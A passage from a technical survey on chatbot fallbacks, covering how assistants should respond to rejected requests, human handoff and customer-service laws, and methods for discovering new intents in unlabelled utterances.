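6. If the goal is unclear, ask about the missing detail. For "I need help with my card", the bank assistant could ask what has happened to it.

If the user's next attempt also fails, the system should hand off, or admit that it can't help if no agent is available.

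The table applies this procedure to four messages that a German smartwatch assistant rejected. The messages come from *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (Schneider, Mercier and colleagues, 2026), and all but the third are translated here.

| Message | Cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| "package leaflet and ask your doctor or your pharmacy" | The microphone picked up background sound, apparently a medicine advert | Stay silent |
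| "Explain to me your" | The microphone cut off the end | Ask the user to repeat the question |
| "Pultmessen" | The speech recognizer misheard "Puls messen" (measure pulse) | Offer to measure the user's pulse |
| "Assistant, play the song by Roger Whittaker" | The assistant can't play songs | Explain that it can't |

The system should offer supported intents before explaining what it can't do, because a detector often can't distinguish an oddly worded supported request from a near out-of-scope one, but the user can. For example, if a user asks when the water bill is due, the assistant can offer to check the balance. If the user declines, it can explain that it has no information about due dates.

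### Fallbacks on a smartwatch

The watch in Schneider and colleagues' study is for older and chronically ill people in German-speaking countries. Its 18 skills include calling for help, measuring a pulse, setting reminders and answering general questions. Google's Dialogflow matched each transcribed message to an intent and triggered the fallback when its confidence was below the threshold. Over six months in 2024 and 2025, this happened for 6–7% of all requests.

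The logs held 7,857 such messages from more than 500 people, most of them aged 60 to 90. The researchers removed mid-dialogue replies, exact duplicates and empty transcripts, then labelled the remaining 3,030 utterances and published them as VoxFallbacks.

| Kind of message | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not meant for the assistant | 2,138 | 70.6% |
| Clear request that the assistant supports | 731 | 24.1% |
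| Clear request that it does not support | 103 | 3.4% |
| Too vague or incomplete | 52 | 1.7% |
| Several competing requests | 6 | 0.2% |

Most of these messages needed no answer. The share is probably higher in the raw logs, because unintended input grew the most when the researchers ran a classifier over all 7,857 messages.

Of the 892 messages that users addressed to the watch, 82% asked for something it supports and 12% clearly asked for something it doesn't, so "I can't do that" would have been the wrong reply to most of these messages. Many of the supported requests were for facts, news or stories, and people can phrase such requests in more ways than a request to set a timer.

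VoxFallbacks contains only rejected messages, so the 3.4% excludes false acceptances and does not measure how often users make OOS requests. If Dialogflow had confidently matched the Roger Whittaker request to the news skill, the user would have heard the news and the message would never have entered the dataset. This assistant also answers general-knowledge questions, so fewer requests fall outside its scope than would for a bank assistant. The OOS share was far higher in HINT3, which includes both accepted and rejected messages.

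The labels are fairly consistent. On a shared sample of 350 messages, three annotators reached a kappa of 0.76, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. But they worked from transcripts that left out the rest of the conversation, so they sometimes had to guess what a user meant.

### Choosing the response automatically

Schneider and colleagues used these labels to test a two-stage router. The first stage separates messages meant for the assistant from the rest. The second assigns each intended message to one of the 18 skills or labels it unsupported or unclear. They compared three small language models with logistic regression, a simple classifier, on embeddings from two encoders (E5 and BGE-M3). For the language models, the table shows results without examples in the prompt. All figures are percentages, and the first-stage figures treat intended messages as the positive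 class.

| Model | First stage: precision | First stage: recall | First stage: F1 | Second stage: accuracy | Second stage: macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 with logistic regression | 81.0 | 90.0 | 85.2 | 82.3 | 78.0 |
| BGE-M3 with logistic regression | 80.6 | 87.9 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 81.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 76.3 | 84.5 | 80.2 | 75.4 | 72.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 44.3 | 92.9 | 60.0 | 75.9 | 67.9 |
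| GPT-4.1 nano | 81.7 | 74.8 | 78.0 | 76.2 | 72.1 |

The classifiers were also faster, taking about 40 milliseconds per message, nearly all of it to compute the embedding, while the language models took 188 to 643 milliseconds. Adding examples to the prompt raised Gemma's first-stage F1 to 81.8%, but it made Qwen label almost every message as "intended". This cut Qwen's accuracy to 44.8%, below the 70.6% that ignoring every message would have scored.

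This comparison favours the classifiers, which trained on four fifths of the labelled messages in each round of testing. The language models had no such training, and all three were small. The results are good evidence that a team with labelled logs can do this job without a language model, but they don't show how a larger model would perform.

Even the best first stage, E5 with logistic regression, would ignore about 90 of the 892 intended messages and respond to about 190 of the 2,138 unintended ones, based on its precision and recall. Schneider and colleagues consider a wrong or intrusive action riskier than an unnecessary clarifying question, and they call a missed emergency highly damaging, yet their evaluation counts all errors equally. On a watch that people use to call for help, staying silent is safe only if the first stage almost never suppresses such a call. Schneider and colleagues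 don't report how often it does.

Written chat has no background speech, so its rejections have other causes. Reinkemeier and Gnewuch studied 21,736 messages to a large insurance company, of which 5,668 (26%) led to a breakdown in the conversation. They grouped the breakdowns into four types and built a classifier that can identify the type while the customer is still in the chat.

### Which responses users prefer

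*Resilient Chatbots* (Ashktorab, Jain and colleagues, 2019) compares eight ways for a text chatbot to respond when its confidence in every intent is low.

| Strategy | What the chatbot does | A complaint from participants |
|---|---|---|
| Top response | Acts on the most probable intent without mentioning any doubt | It began a process nobody wanted |
| Repeat | Admits that it didn't understand and repeats its opening prompt | It gave the user nothing to work with |
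| Confirmation | Asks whether the most probable intent is right | It made the conversation longer |
| Options | Lists several likely intents and "none of the above" | There was more to read |
| Defer | Transfers the user to a human agent | The user had to wait |
| Keyword highlight | Highlights the words that led to its answer | It was wordy and repetitive |
| Keyword confirmation | Names those words and asks whether it understood | It made the conversation longer |
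| Out-of-vocabulary explanation | Highlights the words it did not recognize | It seemed not to know simple words |

Participants read pairs of scripted chats about shopping, banking or travel, and chose the chatbot they preferred. In the banking chats, a customer wants to add a daughter to a credit card, and the classifier mistakes this for adding a new card. Half of the chats succeeded on the user's second attempt, and the other half failed again. Ashktorab and colleagues dropped the 40% of participants who failed attention checks, which left 203 people and 1,624 comparisons.

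They ranked the strategies with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each strategy *i* a score *θ<sub>i</sub>* and assumes that the probability of it beating strategy *j* is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

Offering options ranked highest, ahead of each of the other seven strategies by a statistically significant margin. Participants found it quick, and some valued "none of the above" as a way out. The out-of-vocabulary explanation ranked second. Unlike a plain request to rephrase, it showed people which words to change.

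Participants ranked a handoff to a human last when the second attempt succeeded and second when it failed. In a regression that accounted for differences between participants, the odds of preferring the handoff were about four times as high after a failure as after a success. For asking the user to repeat, the odds were about four times as high after a success.

These preferences apply best to supported requests that a classifier missed. In the successful chats, the chatbot eventually provided what the user wanted, so the request was in scope. For an OOS request, the only right option would be "none of the above". Participants also only read the chats, and Ashktorab and colleagues acknowledge that a real list of options might leave out the right intent.

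People may want less explanation when they don't have to rephrase anything. In *Oh, Sorry, I Think I Interrupted You*, a 2024 study of a robot that coaches people on their well-being, users described 12 mistakes the robot might make and selected one or more suitable responses. They chose a brief apology 48 times, doing nothing 32 times, an empathic response 15 times, instructions on using the robot 10 times, and a technical explanation 6 times. One user wanted only a quick apology for the disruption. Silence can therefore be a reasonable response to a small mistake, even when the user was talking to the system.

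### The cost of asking again

Each question delays the user, and repeated questions can make an assistant look incompetent. Participants in the 2019 study liked a chatbot that checked before acting, but some thought less of it when it kept asking for confirmation. People who enjoy casual conversation with chatbots were more likely to prefer getting the top response without being asked a question first.

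The earlier base-rate example, in which the detector rejected 475 in-scope requests and 425 OOS ones, helps show when an assistant should stop asking users to clarify. Suppose the assistant offers a list of likely intents after every rejection, and the list includes the right one for 80% of the in-scope requests. If users always choose correctly, this resolves 380 requests and leaves 95 in-scope and 425 OOS requests unresolved.

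| | In scope | OOS | OOS share |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the rejection | 475 | 425 | 47% |
| After the user turns down every option | 95 | 425 | 82% |

A second list of options could help at most 18% of the remaining users. This supports offering options once, then explaining the system's limits or handing the user to a person, which fits users' preference for a human after a failed attempt.

Clarifying questions have a similar limit, since a system that keeps narrowing down an out-of-scope request can lead the user to settle for something close to it.

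### Explaining a limit correctly

An explanation of what an assistant can't do has to be true. Of the 834 clear requests in VoxFallbacks, 88% were for something the watch supports. A user who hears that the watch can't do something may never ask for it again.

A language model can write a more specific explanation than a fixed message, but it needs accurate information about the software. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What the LLM Should Not Say*, using an assistant for software that analyses the brain's electrical activity from seven sensors. They asked two language models 36 questions under four conditions, ranging from a generic prompt to a full description of the hardware, the software's functions and the limits of the results.

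With the full description, the models rejected 8.3% of feasible requests, down from 27.8%. The share of responses that were fully correct, complete and free of false claims rose from 26.4% to 66.7%. However, a description of only the hardware and software scored slightly higher on a strict measure of safe responses. Xu and colleagues tested their own company's product on a small set of questions, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

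When a bank assistant rejects a request, it should distinguish between what it can't do and what the bank doesn't do. If it can't close a customer's account, it should say which branch or phone line can. A customer who asks for travel insurance that the bank doesn't sell should be told so directly, because a handoff would only add a wait before the same answer.

### Handing the conversation to a person

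The system should hand the user over to a person when the user asks for one, when a mistake could do serious harm, when staff can do something the assistant can't, or when an attempt at repair has failed. Single words are poor triggers for a handoff. Two of the messages that Schneider and colleagues publish mention the emergency function only to rule it out, including one that means "No, not the emergency, just say call Jürgen". A rule that called for help at every mention of "Notfall" (emergency) would do so by mistake in both cases.

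The agent should receive the user's own words, the options the user turned down, any details already given and the result of any identity check. If the system passed on only its best guess at the intent, it would also pass on any mistake in that guess. Choosing which team gets the conversation is another intent classification, and it can fail in the same way, as it did in Marín's tests when the right queue was missing. A general queue for unclear cases lets the router avoid choosing a specific team when none fits.

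Staffing limits how many rejected requests can be handed to an agent. If each conversation takes an agent six minutes, handing off all 900 rejected requests in the example takes 90 hours, more than half of it spent on requests that the assistant supports. Offering users the likely intents first reduces the handoffs to 520, or 52 hours.

Waiting times rise much faster than the number of handoffs. The table uses the Erlang C formula, a standard model of call centres, for ten agents who spend an average of six minutes on each conversation. The formula assumes that customers arrive at random and never give up.

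| Handoffs per hour | Share of agents' time in use | Average wait in minutes | Answered within three minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70% | 0.4 | 95% |
| 80 | 80% | 1.2 | 85% |
| 90 | 90% | 4.0 | 59% |

Increasing handoffs by only 12.5%, from 80 to 90 an hour, more than triples the average wait. A slightly stricter rejection threshold could cause such an increase, as could an event that prompts questions nobody planned for, such as the lockdown in HINT3. In practice, some customers give up, which shortens the queue for others but leaves their own requests unresolved.

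Customers weigh the wait for a human agent against the chance that a chatbot will fail. *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (2025) asked 400 people to describe a recent customer-service episode. They usually had to wait for an agent and reached chatbots faster, but agents resolved requests much more reliably. People may bring harder problems to agents, so the survey probably understates how much more reliable agents are on the same request.

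A simple calculation shows when it saves time to start with the chatbot. Let *t* be the time spent with the chatbot, *s* the chance that it resolves the request, and *h* the time an agent takes, including the wait. Starting with the chatbot is quicker on average if

$$t < s\,h$$

If a chatbot has a 40% chance of resolving a request that would take an agent seven minutes, using the chatbot first saves time on average if it takes less than 2.8 minutes. It would save time if it resolved or handed off the request within two minutes, but not if it spent four minutes on repeated questions.

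### Laws on reaching a person

Several governments now regulate how customers get from an automated system to a person. Spain's Law 10/2025, one of the strictest, bans automated systems as the only form of customer service (BOE, 2025). A chatbot must let customers ask for a person at any point in the conversation. The company must answer 95% of those requests in under three minutes on average, and it may not cut off a customer because the wait is too long.

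The Spanish law covers basic services such as energy, water and transport, and other companies with at least 250 employees, more than €50 million in turnover or more than €43 million in assets. For banks, it applies where the financial sector's own rules leave gaps. According to Kiwa's *Ley 10/2025 de Servicios de Atención a la Clientela*, companies have until 28 December 2026 to comply. If the three-minute limit applies to individual waits, the ten agents in the table could meet it at 70 handoffs an hour but not at 80.

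California's AB 1609, enacted on 28 September 2026, allows more time. CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) records that businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue must make a good-faith effort to connect a customer with an agent within 15 minutes of a request during business hours, or to schedule an appointment. An earlier version set the limit at five minutes. Penalties are up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, gives the starting date as 1 January 2027 and the limit for a scheduled appointment as one business day.

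Reaching a person quickly doesn't guarantee an answer. In June 2026, a business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2026) asked legislators to clarify whether any live representative would satisfy the 15-minute rule or only one who could resolve the issue. The enacted definition of an agent covers anyone who provides customer service or support for the business and doesn't mention the ability to resolve a request, so a company could meet the time limit with staff who only take messages.

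In the European Union, the clearest right to human intervention covers financial services. *Directive 2023/2673* (2023) has applied since 19 June 2026 to financial contracts made at a distance. If a trader uses chatbots or automated advice, consumers can ask for human intervention to understand how a contract would affect their finances, according to a summary from the European Parliament. The right applies before they sign and, according to Lexgo, afterwards where justified.

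*EU consumer law and AI chatbots* (LexisNexis, 2025) found no equivalent right across other sectors. But *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot* (Wilson, July 2026) reported that new EU rules would soon let shoppers ask for human help.

New York City has proposed rules that would require businesses to offer a simple way to reach a person and to make automated help relevant (Davy, 2026, *Alexei Klestoff on Proposed NYC Customer Service Chatbot Law*). Elliott (2026) complains in *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* that the US federal government still leaves some consumers stuck with chatbots while states pass their own laws.

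Under such laws, a system must not miss a request for a person. A classifier could still miss one, as in Qian and colleagues' example of the customer with a retirement account. An always-visible button avoids this problem because it connects the customer to an agent without any classification. If customers type or speak the request instead, the system should check for it before applying the rejection threshold.

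## Discovering new intents in unlabelled requests

When many people ask an assistant for the same unsupported thing, its developers may want to add an intent for it. Intent discovery groups unlabelled utterances by what users want, so developers can find such requests without reading every message. It normally runs offline on stored conversations.

The log of rejected requests is a natural place to search for new intents, though many of its requests are in scope (475 of the 900 in the earlier example). The log also lacks the OOS requests that the classifier accepted. These tend to resemble known intents, so a search of the log could miss the new intents most similar to existing ones. Searching all the traffic avoids this problem, but most of it will belong to known intents.

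### Versions of the task

In unsupervised discovery, none of the utterances have labels. In semi-supervised discovery, developers have labelled some utterances of the known intents, and the unlabelled utterances include both known and new intents. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) define both versions in *A Clustering Framework for Unsupervised and Semi-supervised New Intent Discovery*. For the semi-supervised version, they label about 10% of each known intent's utterances, which is roughly 700 of the 9,003 utterances in BANKING77 when three quarters of its 77 intents are known.

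An easier version of the task assumes that every unlabelled utterance has a new intent, as if a perfect detector had already removed those with known intents. In *Large Language Models Meet Open-World Intent Discovery and Recognition*, Song, He and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT on this version and on generalized intent discovery, which requires one classifier that recognizes both the known and the new intents.

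### Scoring a set of clusters

Suppose a shop's assistant has stored these six invented refund requests. The shop refunds cheap items at once, but wants expensive ones back first.

| | Request | Reason | Required action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | My £4 mug arrived broken, can I get a refund? | Damaged | Refund at once |
| 2 | The £6 lampshade came cracked, I'd like my money back | Damaged | Refund at once |
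| 3 | My £900 laptop has a smashed screen, please refund me | Damaged | Arrange a return |
| 4 | You sent the wrong £5 phone case, refund please | Wrong item | Refund at once |
| 5 | I ordered a £700 grey sofa and got a green one, I want a refund | Wrong item | Arrange a return |
| 6 | This £450 bike isn't the model I bought, please refund it | Wrong item | Arrange a return |

Annotators have labelled the requests by reason, and a clustering method has produced the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so the accuracy measure first pairs each cluster with a different label, using the pairing that matches the most requests to their annotated labels. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing without trying every possible one. Here the first cluster is paired with "damaged" and the second with "wrong item", which makes five of the six requests correct, or 83%.

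Normalized mutual information (NMI) measures how much the cluster *C* reveals about the label *Y*:

$$\text{NMI} = \frac{2\,I(Y;C)}{H(Y) + H(C)}$$

*H* is entropy, and the mutual information *I* is how much knowing the cluster reduces the entropy of the label. In the example, *I* is 0.32, *H*(*Y*) is 0.69 and *H*(*C*) is 0.64, so NMI is 48%.

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) counts pairs. Six utterances form 15 pairs, of which 6 share a reason, 7 share a cluster and 4 share both. Random clusters of the same sizes would give 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8 pairs that share both, and ARI measures the improvement on that number as a fraction of the largest possible improvement:

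$$\text{ARI} = \frac{4 - 2.8}{\frac{1}{2}(6 + 7) - 2.8} = 32\%$$

The table compares this result with other ways of grouping the same requests. All figures are percentages.

| Clusters | Accuracy | NMI | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5, 6} | 83 | 48 | 32 |
| {1, 2}, {3}, {4, 5, 6} | 83 | 81 | 71 |
| Every request alone | 33 | 56 | 0 |
| {1, 2, 4}, {3, 5, 6} | 67 | 8 | −11 |

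The second and third rows have the same accuracy, although leaving the laptop request ungrouped does less damage than putting it in the wrong group. A method that groups nothing still scores 56% on NMI. Because NMI favours small clusters, a high score is less impressive on a dataset with many intents, and ARI is the safer measure when methods produce different numbers of clusters.

### Clustering and training in turn

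The simplest method embeds every utterance and groups the embeddings around *K* centres with k-means. With embeddings from an unmodified BERT model, this gives an accuracy of only 16% on BANKING77. DeepAligned, a semi-supervised method from 2021, improves the embeddings by alternating between clustering and training:

1. It fine-tunes BERT to classify the labelled utterances of the known intents, then discards the final layer and keeps the encoder.
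2. It embeds all the training utterances and groups them with k-means.
3. It renumbers the clusters to match those of the previous round.
4. It trains the encoder and a new final layer to predict each utterance's cluster number, as if that number were a label, and returns to step 2.

Renumbering matters because k-means numbers its clusters arbitrarily. Suppose the centres of clusters 1 and 2 are at 0 and 10 on a line, and in the next round cluster 1 is at 9 and cluster 2 is at 1. The clusters have hardly changed, but using the new numbers would train the final layer to reverse all its predictions. DeepAligned pairs the old and new centres to minimise the total distance between them. Keeping the new numbers gives a total of 18 and swapping them gives 2, so DeepAligned swaps them.

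The first step also trains the encoder to represent the differences between utterances that matter. If the shop's known intents separate requests by reason, the new clusters should tend to as well.

However, cluster numbers are only guesses at the intents, so the model trains each round on the previous round's mistakes. *New Intent Discovery with Pre-training and Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduces MTP-CLNN, which is designed to avoid this. In the first stage, BERT learns to classify utterances from a different, labelled dataset and to fill in missing words in utterances from the target domain. In the second, MTP-CLNN finds each utterance's nearest neighbours, then moves the utterance's representation closer to theirs and further from those of other utterances. Ordinary contrastive training without labels counts only an altered copy of the same utterance as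 a match, so it can push apart two requests with the same intent.

The table shows how much each stage adds to clustering accuracy, in per cent, with no labels from the target domain. M-CID is a set of questions about COVID-19 with 16 intents.

| Embeddings | BANKING77 | StackOverflow | M-CID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified BERT | 16.3 | 13.9 | 33.8 |
| After the first stage | 58.0 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
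| After both stages | 65.9 | 81.4 | 79.1 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first stage, which depends on labels from the other dataset, CLINC150. The stage used 120 of that dataset's 150 intents, the number that remain without its banking and credit-card domains. The method therefore learned from human decisions about what counts as an intent in domains other than banking.

USNID (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) can work without labelled data. It first trains on paired copies of each utterance with random words erased, then alternates between clustering and training, as DeepAligned does. But it starts each round of k-means from the previous round's centres, so the cluster numbers usually carry over without a separate matching step. Its training also combines cluster numbers with contrastive comparisons between individual utterances.

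Labels from other datasets still seem to help a great deal. *NILC* (Wang, Yang and Lin, 2025) tested unsupervised USNID and found accuracies of 55.1% on BANKING77, 69.2% on StackOverflow and 57.4% on M-CID, 11 to 22 points below MTP-CLNN's published results. With labels for some known intents, USNID scored higher than MTP-CLNN on all three datasets.

### How many intents are there?

K-means needs the number of clusters in advance. Most experiments supply the true number, which a company searching its own logs doesn't know.

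DeepAligned estimates the number of intents by running k-means once with far too many clusters and counting only those of at least average size. If it divides 1,000 requests into 20 clusters, the average size is 50, so an intent with only 30 requests would not be counted. USNID also starts with too many clusters, but it counts only the sufficiently dense ones and uses labelled examples to recognize clusters of known intents. Zhang and colleagues found that USNID's estimates were closer to the true number than those of the other methods they tested. A density rule is less likely to exclude rare intents, but it may miss an intent that people express in many different ways.

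Underestimating the number of intents forces different intents into the same cluster, while overestimating it splits single intents across several clusters. Splitting is easier for a review team to fix, because a reviewer can merge two clusters after glancing at a few examples from each but has to sort a mixed cluster utterance by utterance. The online marketplace Allegro deliberately sets the number too high for this reason, as Chrabrowa, Hadeliya and colleagues (2023) explain in *Going beyond research datasets*.

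### Language models that name, rewrite and compare

NILC adds a language model to the clustering itself. It embeds the utterances with USNID's encoder and groups them with k-means, then gives GPT-4o mini ten utterances from each cluster and asks for one sentence that represents them all. The embedding of that sentence, *θ<sub>k</sub>*, becomes a second centre alongside the usual centroid *c<sub>k</sub>*. NILC then assigns each utterance embedding *z* to the cluster *k* with the lowest cost:

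$$\lVert z - c_k \rVert^2 + \alpha\,(1 - \cos(z, \theta_k)) + \beta \cos(z, \theta_{k'})$$

Here *k′* is the cluster whose summary is most similar to that of *k*, so the last term penalises assignments to *k* that would fit *k′* just as well. The constants *α* and *β* weight the two summary-based terms.

Next, NILC selects the ten utterances whose assignments are least certain. For each one, it gives the language model summaries and examples of the current cluster and ten nearby clusters. The model picks the theme that fits best and rewrites the utterance as a clear example of it. One StackOverflow title, "Confusion regarding laziness", became a question about laziness in functional programming languages such as Haskell. NILC keeps the new embedding only if it lowers the clustering objective.

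That condition checks only whether the new sentence fits a cluster, so a rewrite can pass even if it changes what the user meant. A rare request with its own intent is likely to be uncertain, and rewriting it could hide that intent by turning the request into an example of a more common one. With only ten rewrites per round, this should affect few utterances, but some of them may express the new intents that a discovery system is meant to find.

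Wang and colleagues compared NILC with earlier methods in the semi-supervised setting. The IntentGPT figures below come from its own developers. All figures are percentages.

| Method | BANKING77: accuracy | NMI | ARI | CLINC150: accuracy | NMI | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAligned | 63.7 | 79.1 | 52.5 | 86.5 | 93.9 | 79.8 |
| MTP-CLNN | 75.3 | 84.6 | 64.3 | 89.3 | 95.4 | 84.2 |
| USNID | 78.5 | 87.7 | 69.9 | 90.2 | 96.5 | 86.5 |
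| IntentGPT with GPT-4 | 77.2 | 85.9 | 66.7 | 88.8 | 96.1 | 84.8 |
| NILC | 81.1 | 87.7 | 71.3 | 91.9 | 96.9 | 88.3 |

NILC's lead over USNID is small here, and larger without labels. On M-CID, it raised unsupervised accuracy from 57.4% to 68.8%. The cause of that gain is unclear, because removing the summaries lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points and removing the rewriting by only 1.2. On StackOverflow, NILC scored 7.4 points higher than USNID, but removing either component lowered accuracy by just 0.2 points. The two components may partly substitute for each other, or some of the gain may come from other differences in the clustering procedure. The ablation doesn't include a version without both, which would help to settle this. The unsupervised comparison also leaves out MTP-CLNN, whose published accuracy is higher than NILC's on BANKING77, StackOverflow and M-CID.

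Each round calls the language model once per cluster and ten more times for the rewrites. Three rounds on BANKING77 take only 261 calls for about 13,000 utterances.

Comparing utterances in pairs takes many more model calls. In *LEDGER*, Wang and Zhou (2026) retrieve 60 candidates for each text and have a small Gemma 4 model score each candidate from 0 to 1 on how likely it is to belong to the same category as the text. They use the scores to train a network to produce new embeddings that place texts the model grouped together close to each other. On BANKING77's test queries, this raised k-means accuracy from 60.6% to 73.7% with one encoder. It took six calls per text, or about 22,000 for a dataset of average size (3,645 texts). A second encoder can be trained to imitate the new embeddings, so later texts need no calls.

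### Growing a list of labels

A language model can also sort the requests itself. Song and colleagues gave ChatGPT five BANKING77 queries for each new intent and asked it to divide them into the right number of groups. Its accuracy was 88% with five new intents, 78% with ten and 58% with fifteen, while DeepAligned's fell from 100% to 75%. ChatGPT left some queries out and put others in several groups. Adding labelled examples of known intents lowered ChatGPT's accuracy with five new intents from 88% to 75%.

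*IntentGPT* (Rodriguez, Botzer and colleagues, 2024) processes utterances in batches of 16. The model labels each utterance with an intent from a list or creates a new one, which is added to the list for later batches. The ablation below removes the list from the prompt. Three quarters of the intents were known from the start.

| Model and dataset | True number of intents | Number found without the list | Number found with the list |
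|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, CLINC150 | 150 | 1,484 | 241 |
| GPT-4, CLINC150 | 150 | 1,038 | 149 |
| GPT-3.5, BANKING77 | 77 | 997 | 120 |
| GPT-4, BANKING77 | 77 | 1,322 | 102 |

Without a list of the intents found so far, the model keeps giving the same intent new names. But the list grows with every discovery, which makes each prompt longer and more expensive. When Rodriguez and colleagues included only the 50 intents most similar to the current batch, the number of intents GPT-4 produced on CLINC150 rose from 159 to 237 and its accuracy fell from 85.4% to 78.8%. GPT-4's training data may have included these datasets' intent names.

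RAILS (Oliya, Sawczuk and Białobrzeski, 2026), which the customer-service software company Zendesk uses to find topics in support tickets, keeps prompts short and handles duplicate labels afterwards. It processes tickets in batches of 15. For each ticket, it retrieves the five most similar labels from a stored pool, and a language model reuses one of them, writes a new one or marks the ticket as noise. If a new label's embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.85 with that of an existing label, the system merges the two. It processes the first batches almost one at a time, so that the most common labels are in the pool before many batches run at once.

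On six public datasets, RAILS with Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 59.3% accuracy, compared with 51.2% for the best earlier method based on a language model and 36.2% for k-means with the true number of clusters. The RAILS prompts included examples of how specific the labels should be, written separately for each dataset, which k-means did not have. The choice of language model mattered far more than the choice of encoder. Average accuracy was 48.8% with Amazon's cheaper Nova Lite, the model Zendesk uses in production.

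The production test covered about 110,000 tickets from each of four businesses. Zendesk's previous system, which used the density-based algorithm HDBSCAN, assigned no topic to 34–40% of tickets for three of the businesses. RAILS assigned topics to 93–96% of tickets for all four. It took about 20 minutes per business, up from 4 with the previous system, but that is fast enough for a weekly job. At list prices, the model calls for 100,000 tickets cost $1.08 with Nova Lite and $59.16 with Sonnet 4.5.

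About 78% of the new labels merged into existing ones. Oliya and colleagues included this merging step to catch synonyms, but it relies on a distance threshold, so it has the same weakness as the detectors in earlier sections. If "cancel account" is close enough to "cancel card", the step merges a new intent into an existing one.

### When a cluster is not an intent

The last row of the toy results, {1, 2, 4} and {3, 5, 6}, groups the refund requests by required action. This grouping is coherent, and more useful than grouping by reason if the developers want to automate refunds. However, its ARI against labels based on reason is −11%, which is worse than chance. The six sentences alone don't determine which grouping is correct. The required action depends on the shop's rule about expensive items, which the customers never mention.

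Public data contain a milder version of this problem. Wang and Zhou point out that the MASSIVE dataset labels the same utterances with both 59 intents and 18 broader scenarios, so a method can score well on one set of labels and badly on the other with the same clusters. When they stated the criterion in LEDGER's prompt, by adding the setting and one sentence about what a category means, average accuracy over seven datasets rose from 67.1% to 70.7%, but a more explicit instruction lowered it by 1.5 points. The two sets of MASSIVE labels differ mainly in how fine they are, whereas the two refund groupings cut across each other, which is harder to repair by splitting or merging clusters.

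Zendesk's evaluation suggests how far two reasonable groupings can differ. To create reference labels, Oliya and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 group up to 4,000 tickets per business and choose how specific the topics should be. Against this reference, RAILS had an ARI of 44% for a food-delivery business but only 14% for a social network. It beat the previous system on all four businesses. Some of the disagreement must come from mistakes by the weaker Nova Lite, but some probably comes from different choices about where to divide topics. Without human labels, these scores can't separate the two.

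### Evidence from customer service

DSTC11, a 2023 dialogue research challenge, tested intent discovery on conversations between customers and human agents. In one task, systems grouped utterances that annotators had already marked as stating an intent. In the other, systems proposed a set of intents with example utterances, and the organizers trained a classifier on each proposal and measured how well it sorted new utterances. The second task comes closer to testing whether clusters can serve as intents, although systems were still scored against human labels.

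At Allegro, Chrabrowa and colleagues tested an earlier semi-supervised method, CDAC, on both public and company data. They averaged five clustering measures.

| Dataset | Intents | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 150 | 70.4 |
| BANKING77 | 77 | 61.8 |
| Allegro, purchases | 22 | 52.9 |
| Allegro, deliveries | 23 | 42.3 |
| Allegro, sellers' customers | 105 | 39.2 |

The scores for purchases and deliveries are lower even though these datasets have far fewer intents. Their messages are emails about five times as long as a BANKING77 query and often contain irrelevant passages. Some intents are also much more common than others. The company datasets are in Polish and were tested with a different encoder, so the comparison is only approximate.

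Allegro's logs contain information that public datasets lack. Training on the staff's replies as well as the customers' messages raised the purchase score from 52.9% to 66.4%. Starting from an encoder also trained to predict the rough topic tags that staff add to emails raised it to 83.2%. A reply can show what the staff did about a message, which may be why it helps identify intents that the customer's words leave unclear. Replies alone gave slightly worse results than messages alone, perhaps because many were generic acknowledgements. The tags helped less on the third dataset, which contains messages between buyers and sellers, a kind of message that Allegro's staff had not tagged.

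### From a cluster to a supported intent

Allegro's reviewers see each cluster with five representative sentences and the current intent classifier's predictions, to help them tell new intents from known ones. They decide which clusters to adopt, then label every message in those clusters before any of them become training data. The company had started with 100 intents, and its experts could no longer find new ones by hand. The system led to about 50 more and cut the time to define new intents from weeks to days. Over 90% of the messages in adopted clusters had the cluster's intent, but that figure excludes the clusters reviewers rejected.

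Reviewers decide both whether the messages in a cluster belong together and whether the assistant should support them as an intent. For the refund requests, someone has to choose whether to group them by the customer's reason or by the action requested, write a definition that settles borderline cases, and confirm that the assistant can carry out the request. Some coherent clusters should stay unsupported. If thousands of customers want travel insurance that the bank doesn't sell, a better fallback response is more useful than a new intent.

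Adding an intent also makes some old labels wrong. Messages about the new intent may be labelled OOS in the training data or in the validation set used to set the rejection threshold. Unless the team relabels them, the classifier will learn to reject requests it should now accept.

Retraining brings the further risk of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned about old intents while learning new ones. Pisante and Formentin (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Continual Learning for Open-World Intent Discovery Under an evolving Label Space*, automate the whole cycle and take two precautions against this. They keep 5,000 earlier examples and mix them into later training, and they add a penalty for changing important weights:

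$$\frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{*})^2$$

Here *θ<sub>i</sub>*\* is the value of weight *i* after the previous round, *F<sub>i</sub>* estimates how much the old intents depend on that weight, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty.

The system treats an utterance as possibly new only if the classifier has low confidence, the embedding is uncertain and few known utterances lie nearby. It then clusters these candidates and automatically adds an intent for each cluster that is large, dense and certain enough. In tests that started with 50 known intents and added two batches of 50, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 64.0% after the first batch and then stabilized. Between 84% and 88% of the utterances the system classified as new were new, and it detected 51–57% of all new utterances.

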